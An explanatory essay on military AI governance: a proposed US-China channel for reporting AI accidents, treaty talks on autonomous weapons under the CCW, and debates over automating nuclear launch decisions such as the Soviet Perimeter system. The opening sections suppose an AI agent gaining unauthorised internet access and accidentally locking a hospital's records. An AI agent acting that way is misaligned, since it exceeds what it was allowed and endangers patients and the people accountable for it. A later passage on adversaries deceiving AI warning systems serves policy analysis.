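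The company must then tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a company might wait because it fears lawsuits and lost customers, or because it hopes the hospital will blame someone else.

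Officials in Washington must next decide whether to notify Beijing. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, and gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would notify Beijing when the agent first got in, perhaps before it locked any records, whereas under Chan's it would wait until patients were in danger. Triolo's lower threshold gives more time to respond but could overwhelm both governments with trivial alerts.

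The rank of the person who takes the call also matters. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. That would suit an incident at a hospital, but Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants both leaders to hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. The technical staff would therefore need the authority to alert a president directly, or at least to reach someone who can.

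American officials might still stay silent if they think China will never find out about the intrusion, because a warning would only embarrass an American company and reveal what its models can do. If they expect China to trace it anyway, telling Beijing first makes the United States look more honest. The channel is therefore likely to work best for accidents that the victim would have discovered without it.

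Finally, Chinese officials must believe the warning. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could use the same channel to claim the attack was an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 such intrusions are attacks and 70 are accidents. Washington sends a warning after 63 of the accidents and falsely claims an accident after 15 of the attacks. Since 15 of the 78 warnings are false, a warning lowers the chance that Beijing is dealing with an attack from 30 per cent to about 19. If Washington lied after every attack, about 32 per cent of its warnings would be false, and a warning would not reassure Beijing.

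The channel also makes silence more suspicious. In the first example, Washington says nothing after 15 attacks and 7 accidents, so 68 per cent of the unannounced intrusions are attacks. If a company fails to notice or report an accident, its country could therefore look guiltier than it would without the channel. This makes companies' reporting to their own governments more important than the telephone line itself.

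Evidence would make a warning more believable. The Americans could identify the agent, show when they shut it down, and provide records that the hospital could compare with its own. But those records might reveal how the agent got in, and Chinese hackers could use the same method elsewhere. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

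China might also decline to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had refused a call from his American counterpart. Relations between the two militaries have since improved, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a joint working group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November. But if that group and the AI channel remain separate, generals could be preparing for an attack while technicians use the AI channel to explain that there was an accident.

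### How much more the relationship can bear

Even people who favour the talks expect little from them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship will allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a rule that might fix their positions. He does think dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

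Events around the Shenzhen summit support his view. A few days before the summit, Washington extended its chip controls to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. In a speech at the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but told Bloomberg that it would not change America's decision to compete with China.

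These doubts weaken the case for larger agreements more than the case for a hotline, which is meant for governments that distrust each other. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". Sisson expects no major breakthrough either, but thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

How well a US-China channel for reporting AI accidents works may depend on what each government sets up at home. Each would have to require its companies to report accidents, hire people who understand the reports, and decide what counts as serious. These arrangements would benefit each country even if the other never used the channel, and any later treaty would need them too. A spoken promise about military AI requires none of this work, and leaders can claim credit for it immediately.

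A deeper objection, from people who want a halt, is that a warning would be of little use if an AI system had escaped everyone's control and neither government could stop it. Warnings help with smaller accidents that leave both countries able to respond, such as a locked hospital database. Limited rules reduce the chance that these accidents lead to war, but they don't slow development, which is also why both governments might accept them.

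Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If they did agree in Shenzhen on human command, they could publish a sentence saying so in Miami, as Biden and Xi did in 2024, without weakening either country's position in the race.

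## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Whatever Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about human involvement applies only to their two countries and only to "major" actions. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want written law that would be open to every country and would limit individual weapons as well as large operations. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause excessive suffering. In November 2026 its members agreed to spend two more years drafting rules but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

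### Two bans and some restrictions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Its official Cordula Droege says in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that a treaty should set red lines. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people directly.

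The argument about prediction starts from existing law, which requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. These judgements depend on where and when the attack happens. If a commander sends a drone to spend twelve hours searching a wide area for tanks, it might find one in an empty field or beside a crowded bus. The commander cannot weigh the harm to the passengers without knowing they will be there.

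Weapons that target people raise a further problem because they would have to recognise from sensor data who may lawfully be attacked. A tank is a military object whoever is driving it, but attacking a soldier becomes illegal the moment they surrender or are badly wounded, and a farmer carrying a rifle may not be a fighter. The UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminals could get hold of these weapons.

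For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) recommends limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as warships and missile launchers. A school that soldiers have turned into a barracks can be a lawful target, but only because of how they are using it, so a person would have to decide to attack it. A ship could still have automatic defences against incoming missiles.

These limits would need careful drafting, because predictability is a matter of degree and negotiators would have to decide how much uncertainty to allow. The ban on targeting people is also narrower than it sounds, since a drone that attacks trucks will kill their drivers. But the ICRC's proposal is much easier to defend than a total ban, because it would still let armies use autonomy in many of the situations where it helps them most and endangers civilians least.

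Supporters also want to act before armies come to depend on these weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as already in use and spreading fast. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked governments to negotiate a new CCW protocol within a year. The UN secretary-general and the pope have also called for binding rules.

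### Why Washington prefers guidance to law

The United States thinks existing law is enough. In a working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), it argues that no one has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or to require new prohibitions. It adds that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. A missile that recognises a tank may kill fewer bystanders than an unguided shell. The United States has made similar arguments since at least 2018, when it submitted a paper called *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*.

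In its paper, the United States also prefers non-binding rules because governments could adopt them sooner and revise them as technology changes. A treaty would apply only to countries that ratified it, so allies fighting together might have to follow different rules. The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument.

The humanitarian argument is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC is not asking for a total ban. Even if some of these weapons protect civilians, others could be too unpredictable to use. The Americans make a stronger argument when they say that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Supporters of a treaty can reply that each government now decides for itself whether its weapons are predictable enough. At a UN meeting in September, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine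 the law.

The United States earlier objected to the timing of treaty talks. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the State Department thought the talks would probably fail while governments disagreed so deeply, and it wanted governments to clarify existing law first. This objection was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now that the experts have agreed on a text.

### Why Moscow wants no new limits

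The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records Russia's delegate telling the September meeting that existing law fully applies and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further limits. He said human control was important, but that each state should decide what form it takes. One army could then require an officer to approve every strike while another required only that someone switch the weapon on, and both could claim to have kept human control.

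Russia also insists on holding the talks in the CCW. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the convention's expert group the best forum because it balances humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and decides by consensus. The United States was willing to help write a new instrument as long as it was not binding, but Russia told the September meeting that the group should remain "a forum for discussions".

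### What voluntary rules have achieved

The United States can cite some success with voluntary rules. In its February 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, it asked governments to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not Russia or China.

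Governments can abandon voluntary commitments as quickly as Washington says they can update them. Support has already faded at a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the REAIM principles in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

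### How one country can stop the talks

The CCW is a general agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members adopt decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a move from discussions to negotiating a ban.

A new protocol would bind only the countries that joined it, so Russia could avoid any new rule by not joining. Its veto also lets it stop other countries from making the rule under the convention. Russia may value that power because a widely accepted ban would make its weapons look illegitimate, even if it never agreed to the ban.

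Members can also use the veto to obstruct a meeting before it reaches any decision. Delegates first have to adopt rules of procedure, and in 2023 Russia refused to confirm them. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) reports that the dispute took up more than a day of a three-day meeting. The members had to work informally, which shut out campaigners and international organisations.

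One advantage of consensus is that it keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the negotiations. It can also produce bans, as it did for blinding lasers in 1995. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, while many think they need autonomous weapons. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, says the CCW has not produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions, but it does not ban any weapon.

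### What the experts agreed in September

The CCW's members set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. In 2023 they asked it to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said they covered five subjects:

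- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- confirmation that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, with related prohibitions and rules
- a requirement for human judgement and control to ensure that their use is lawful
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which depend on people being able to understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

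The description of autonomous weapons was one of the main achievements, because governments had failed for years to agree on one. A draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. On the group's last day, the chair explained that a weapon is covered if it has this capability, whatever its designers intended. A drone that a pilot normally flies is therefore covered if it can also find and attack targets by itself, and a government cannot exempt a weapon by saying that it was designed to have a supervisor.

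The chair also explained that if officers identify a particular column of tanks and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the targets themselves, so the weapon falls outside the description. The description does cover a weapon sent to attack any tank it finds, because the weapon then selects the targets.

The agreement is weaker on human control. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would have addressed officers' approval of a machine's choices without checking them. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control do not require constant, direct human control and that the elements create no new legal obligations.

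Panama regretted that the text gave no practical guidance on how to exercise human judgement. France noted that it did not cover legal reviews of modified weapons or limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The United States also listed reviews of modified weapons as unresolved. An army might approve a drone that attacks only radar stations and later update its software so that it also attacks vehicles. The elements do not specify when such a change requires a new legal review.

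### What happened in Geneva in November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year, while the United States wanted five years of non-binding work. Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* reports that Russia, the United States and Israel were among those that considered the demands for a protocol premature and excessive.

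Russia again objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) describes delegates arguing for hours over a few words until the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose and acted in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a compromise. The diplomats were unnamed and may have wanted to blame Russia, but its conduct in 2023 makes their account more believable.

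The procedural dispute also prevented the conference from reviewing how well countries were complying with the existing protocols. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted this in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) because conflicts and civilian casualties are increasing. Several countries outside the convention could not take part in the negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest.

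The conference gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028, the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form. It could recommend a binding protocol or a non-binding document, or make no recommendation if its members cannot agree.

Nakamitsu said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity. The mandate goes further than the last one because the experts now have to write an instrument instead of a list of possible elements. But any of the 128 members can still block the work, so the mandate's deadline puts pressure only on countries that want a result.

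### Three ways to count support

Campaigners and news reports give very different figures for how many countries support a treaty, because they are counting different things.

| Number of states | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026 calling for negotiations on an instrument | ICRC statement in A News |
| 130 | Support a legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots, cited by Edwards |
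| More than 95 | Expressed support for a treaty during the November conference | Stop Killer Robots, cited by A News |

The committee's figure of 163 is the largest but shows the least commitment, because a country can favour negotiating "an instrument" without wanting it to be binding. The figure of 130 is a campaign group's count of national positions, and it includes countries that did not argue for a treaty in Geneva. The conference count is the best guide to how many countries were willing to press the issue there, and Cyprus Mail's figure of about 100 roughly matches it. If all of those countries belonged to the convention, they would make up about three quarters of its members.

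Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) also counted over 70 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. These included 66 of the CCW's members, just over half. That would have been enough to start negotiations if the CCW decided by majority.

The positions of some important countries are unclear. RBC-Ukraine, which also relies on The Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. But in September France had said that the new mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, and that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. The same article lists China among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to, though in September China had asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. China risks little by sounding open to a treaty while Russia and the United States are blocking it.

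### Continuing the talks or leaving the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could keep working in the CCW until 2028 or negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of earlier weapons bans did. In 1996 the CCW adopted rules on landmines that many governments considered too weak. Canada then invited willing countries to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which they finished in 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Countries that opposed these bans could stay away but could not veto them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

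The UN General Assembly offers another route to a treaty because it decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within days the Assembly adopted it by a large majority. Stop Killer Robots has suggested that states negotiate on autonomous weapons in the Assembly if they cannot do so in the CCW.

Some supporters of a treaty are wary of leaving the CCW. South Africa wants negotiations to begin but told the September meeting that moving them elsewhere could deepen divisions. India and South Korea warned against competing sets of rules. Talks inside the convention could eventually produce an agreement that Russia and the United States accept, though perhaps only if it requires very little of them. The countries that already want the ICRC's two bans could adopt them among themselves fairly soon by negotiating outside the convention.

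Supporters do not have to choose a forum yet. Russia prefers the CCW, where it has a veto that it would lose if the negotiations moved. A credible plan to leave in 2028 would therefore give Russia a reason to accept some limits before then. To be credible, the plan would need a host country and a draft text, because Russia has seen states grow frustrated in Geneva for more than a decade without leaving.

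### What a treaty could do without the main military powers

The United States, Russia and China have not joined the bans on landmines or cluster munitions. But the countries that joined destroyed their stockpiles and stopped production. The landmine ban also seems to have influenced some countries that didn't join. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War, although it has never given up the right to use them.

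A treaty on autonomous weapons could work similarly. Companies in member countries would lose customers for weapons that hunt people, which might keep such weapons from becoming cheap and common enough for armed groups to buy. American forces operating with allies that had joined would have to plan around those allies' legal obligations. Campaigners could also hold other governments to a clear standard, although Russia has shown little concern for such standards.

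Such a treaty would do little to slow military competition between the United States and China. Each would still expect to face the other's autonomous weapons and would have no legal reason to give up its own. The landmine precedent may also be too encouraging, because autonomous weapons are probably more useful in battle than mines. Making a remotely piloted drone autonomous may take only new software, which is much harder to detect than a minefield.

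The treaty could avoid putting its members at a disadvantage by taking effect only after the major military powers had joined. But this would again give each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Several, including the United States and China, have not done so, so it is still not in force.

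Countries that feel threatened may also leave a treaty. ThePrint notes that European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. The United States, which had joined neither that treaty nor the ban on cluster munitions, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. The ICRC's proposal would restrict such countries less than a complete ban on autonomous weapons, since they could still use these weapons against tanks and missiles. But they would have to give up drones that find and kill soldiers without a pilot, which a government expecting a much larger army to invade may decide it needs most.

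## The case for letting machines take military decisions

Governments have several reasons to let machines act alone. A government that expects an invasion may want drones that find and attack soldiers without a pilot. An attack may come too fast for people to respond, or an enemy may jam the link between a weapon and its operator. A nuclear power may want its missiles to fire even after an attack has killed its leaders, or may expect a machine to judge more steadily than a frightened person. These reasons support different kinds of delegation, so an argument for automating a ship's guns may not justify automating a nuclear launch.

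### Attacks that leave no time to think

The argument from speed is easiest to accept at sea. Suppose a missile travelling a kilometre a second comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship. If an officer takes 15 seconds to read the display and give an order, the crew has ten seconds left to stop it. The Pentagon accepts this argument, so its policy requires senior review of many autonomous weapons but exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against such attacks. These systems can still make fatal mistakes. American Patriot batteries, which automate much of air defence, shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen.

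*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) applies the same argument to nuclear war. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the warning time to about 30 minutes, submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15, and hypersonic cruise missiles might cut it to six. In that time, American officials would have to detect the attack, work out what it was, reach the president, choose a response and send the orders. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that the president choose responses in advance for different kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fits, and order the launch.

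O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denies that warning times have shrunk so much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so it gives the president more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could threaten coastal cities, but not the inland command base at Offutt, Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they were also one during the Cold War. Six minutes of warning is therefore a worst case that American planners have faced in some form for decades.

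A fast response also needs a reliable warning. In 1979 William Odom, who worked on the White House national security staff, objected to a new war plan option to launch missiles during an attack. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he called the warning systems "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. He added that the missiles launched in response would hit "empty Soviet silos". An AI system could read the sensors faster than Odom's colleagues could, but it would still reach the wrong answer if the sensors were wrong.

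False alarms are especially dangerous because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system mistakes something harmless for an attack once every ten years, and a real attack comes once every thousand years. There would be 100 false alarms for every real one, so a machine that fired at the first alarm would have about a 99 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake. An alarm is more believable during a crisis, but crises also produce more unusual activity that sensors can misread.

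### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had probably set off the satellites' sensors, which were designed to detect the glare of rocket engines.

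Petrov had reasons to believe the warning. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's "main objective" from 1981 not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department, said in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that his office regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

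People often cite the incident as a reason to keep a person in charge, but it is unclear how close it came to causing a war. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines and colleagues that satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but that commanders did not consider it confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, said that leaders could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If either man was right, Petrov was one of several safeguards, and a machine that had to wait for the same confirmation would not have fired either.

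Petrov also doubted the warning because he thought a real attack would look different, and no one had programmed that doubt into the system. Designers can program a machine to wait for radar confirmation, but it is harder to give it a general sense that something is odd.

Korobushin said Soviet engineers had saved time another way, by automating the delivery of orders so that a decision in Moscow reached every launch site in 13 seconds. This left leaders more than ten of the 14 minutes to decide. A government that is short of time can speed up the other steps before it lets a machine make the decision.

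### How one side's speed takes away the other's time

A government might prefer slow human decisions and still delegate them to machines because its rival has done so. Suppose two neighbouring states have missiles aimed at each other's launchers. A warship explodes near their border, and neither knows why. Suppose also that people need 20 minutes to decide whether to fire, a machine needs one minute, and a missile takes ten minutes to arrive.

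| Minutes after the explosion (illustrative) | People decide on both sides | Only A uses a machine | Machines decide on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can launch | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| A's missiles can hit B's launchers | 30 | 11 | 11 |
| B can launch | 20 | 20, but its launchers may be gone | 1 |

If people make the decisions in both states, each government has 20 minutes to find out that the ship's boiler blew up. Once state A automates its decisions, state B could lose its launchers at minute 11 while its officials are still talking, so B automates too. Neither state then has an advantage, and both have lost 19 of the 20 minutes in which they might have learned about the boiler.

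This is a prisoner's dilemma if A would like the chance to disarm B. If A automates only because it fears that B will, the situation is a trust dilemma, and A would gain by proving that its people still make the decisions. But that would be hard to prove if delegation is only a software setting, which B cannot see.

B has another option if its launchers can survive an attack. If half of them are on trucks that keep moving, its officials can take their full 20 minutes and still retaliate, even after missiles have hit the other half. Lowther and McGiffin consider this option for the United States, which could put its land-based missiles on roads and railways. They object that it would require radically changing a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over a decade, and would mean accepting many American deaths before any response.

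They also consider placing missiles close to a rival's borders, hoping that the shorter decision time would push it to negotiate. They believe similar pressure produced the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The timeline suggests that this plan could be dangerous, since a rival with less time to decide would have more reason to automate. The United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in the 1980s. Kataev called them extremely destabilising, because in a war NATO would have had to fire them or risk losing them to advancing troops.

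Once both sides delegate, their machines may also react to each other. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war", similar to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales and share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. This could happen if A's air defences jammed B's drones, B's system treated the jamming as the start of an attack and fired on the jammer, and A's system fired back at the launcher. Each machine would have followed a reasonable rule, and the exchange might be over before a general could intervene. No one has the authority to suspend a battle between two states the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

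Designers could limit this danger by forbidding some automatic responses. They would still have to guess how the enemy's machines would behave, which the enemy has good reason to keep secret.

### Weapons cut off from their operators

Ukrainian drone makers want autonomy because of jamming. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and if the enemy jams it in the last kilometre, the drone will probably miss. A drone that can recognise a tank in its own camera can finish the attack without the link. This argument applies even if the machine is no faster or better at making decisions than a person, because the person can no longer give orders.

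Militaries can solve much of the jamming problem without letting drones choose their targets. The pilot can select a tank while the link still works and leave the final approach to the drone. A longer flight through jammed territory requires more autonomy, because the drone may have to find a target that no one has seen. Its operator also cannot call it back if the enemy surrenders.

An enemy that can no longer jam a drone may try to deceive it instead, perhaps wasting the drone on a dummy tank. O'Brien thinks deception would be much worse in a system that controlled nuclear weapons. Before a crisis, an adversary would have every reason to flood American sensors with false data, and once fighting began, it might destroy many of them. Human analysts struggle with such gaps too, but they expect misleading information. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that clever adversaries can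 manipulate today's most advanced AI systems. A third country that deceived a nuclear warning system could start a war between two others.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

An attacker might hope to escape retaliation by killing everyone who could order it. A government can remove that hope by ensuring that its missiles will fire anyway. Soviet engineers worked on this problem in the 1970s and came up with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand.

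Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This switches the system on.
2. Equipment at the station checks whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
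3. If both have happened, the station sends a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order, and the missiles launch without their local crews.

In a test on 13 November 1984, a rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the test but at first saw nothing unusual in it.

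Accounts differ on how much people still had to do. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the system, described a larger human role in remarks posted on Daily Kos (2009). He said that three or four officers in a deep bunker checked whether the system was on, whether they had lost all contact with the leadership, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they had the power to launch. He said the Soviets had also drawn up plans to do without the officers but considered this too risky. The difference matters because an officer with the power to launch might refuse, which might not occur to a technician following a procedure.

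The men who worked on the system also contradict one another. In 1992 Korobushin said that an automatic version existed and would respond to light, radioactivity and pressure without anyone pushing a button, though the military would switch it on only in a crisis. The following year Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he had helped design this trigger but that the head of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

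Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, but Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems and should have known what they contained. The command rockets almost certainly existed, and most accounts agree that the system stayed off in normal times. It is uncertain whether sensors alone could ever have fired the rockets. Lowther and McGiffin quote a former commander of Russia's missile forces as saying that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

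The Soviet Perimeter system better supports the argument that automation gives leaders time to wait than the argument that it lets them act faster. Leaders who trusted Perimeter could wait to see whether a warning was real, since their missiles would fire even if they died waiting. Because the Soviets kept the system secret, it could reassure their own leaders but could not deter an American attack.

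The United States left the decision to people. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, it authorised some commanders to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Delegating this authority carries its own risk because more people can start a war, although each of them can also hesitate.

### An American dead hand

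In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) saw "eerie similarities" between Perimeter and the system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Lowther and McGiffin thought their system would go further, because it would choose the response as well as carry it out. It would also act on a warning, before anything had exploded, and so would lose Perimeter's best feature, which is that it waits for an explosion.

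O'Brien lists cheaper ways to keep control of American weapons after a surprise attack. Some missile submarines are always at sea, where an enemy cannot easily find them, and the president could give their commanders sealed orders to open if the government were destroyed. The United States could also build more mobile command posts, or restore in-air refueling for the president's aircraft so it could stay up for extra hours.

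Lowther and McGiffin are less committed to an automated system than their title suggests. They call AI "no panacea" and accept that having only six minutes to decide would remain a fundamental problem even with its help. Their main concern was that the existing plan to modernise the arsenal did not adequately address shrinking decision times.

Poorer nuclear states have fewer alternatives to automation. A government with a few dozen missiles, no submarines at sea and one vulnerable headquarters could lose its ability to retaliate in a single attack. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, argues that states unsure of their ability to retaliate have the most reason to automate, and Rendall and colleagues cite James Johnson's work on AI and nuclear weapons for a similar view. A 2024 paper from the Institute for Security and Technology argues that other countries' vulnerable command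 systems pose a greater danger than America's, because those countries might take risky steps to protect their arsenals in a crisis. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. It does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would follow standing orders.

The states with the strongest reason to automate may therefore be the least able to build reliable sensors, test the software and keep intruders out. A larger power could make automation less attractive to them by giving up the means to destroy their arsenals in a surprise attack, but it may want to keep them in case of war.

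### Whether machines would be calmer

Fear and exhaustion distort human judgement but do not affect machines. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, applies this argument to the battlefield, where a robot with no need to protect itself could wait to see whether a person in a doorway was armed. Lowther and McGiffin expect AI to weigh alternatives in "a thoroughly unemotional manner".

Rendall and colleagues accept that delegation could make decisions more rational, but expect AI to miss things that people grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggests that an AI system programmed to treat both sides as rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that Soviet and American officials avoided. Johnson adds that a system trained on human data will absorb some human biases. These arguments do not establish how current models behave in simulated crises, and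 a model that sounds calm may not decide cautiously.

Fear can also be useful. During an exercise in 1972, officers told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens, and then asked him to push a button. Burr and Savranskaya report that, according to a general who was present, he trembled and asked whether it was definitely an exercise. A machine would not have felt that fear. But Brezhnev had a massive stroke four years later and did very little afterwards, which shows why people look for something steadier than a human leader.

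AI could help frightened officials without replacing them. O'Brien gives the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that American intelligence photographed at a base for nuclear warheads and later in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that matched the photographs in time could have warned American leaders, who were planning an invasion of Cuba, that nuclear warheads might already be there, while leaving them to decide whether to invade.

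### From stopping missiles to launching them

The arguments from speed and jamming are strong for tactical defence, where a person may have only seconds to decide or no working link to the weapon. Waiting for a person often means losing the ship, while a mistake by the machine, though it can be terrible, usually destroys one aircraft or vehicle. Engineers can also fire thousands of practice targets at an air-defence system and measure whether it makes more accurate decisions than its crew.

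No one could show that a machine's judgement in nuclear war was steadier than a human's before relying on it. As Lowther and McGiffin themselves point out, AI learned Go by playing it repeatedly, and nuclear conflict offers no such practice. Speed is a good reason to automate nuclear use only for a state whose weapons or commanders could not survive a first strike. Even that state may be able to hide its weapons or give more commanders authority to respond instead. Automatic retaliation has no role in tactical defence. For nuclear weapons, it is most defensible in the form Hoffman described, in which officers wait for explosions before launching and can still refuse.

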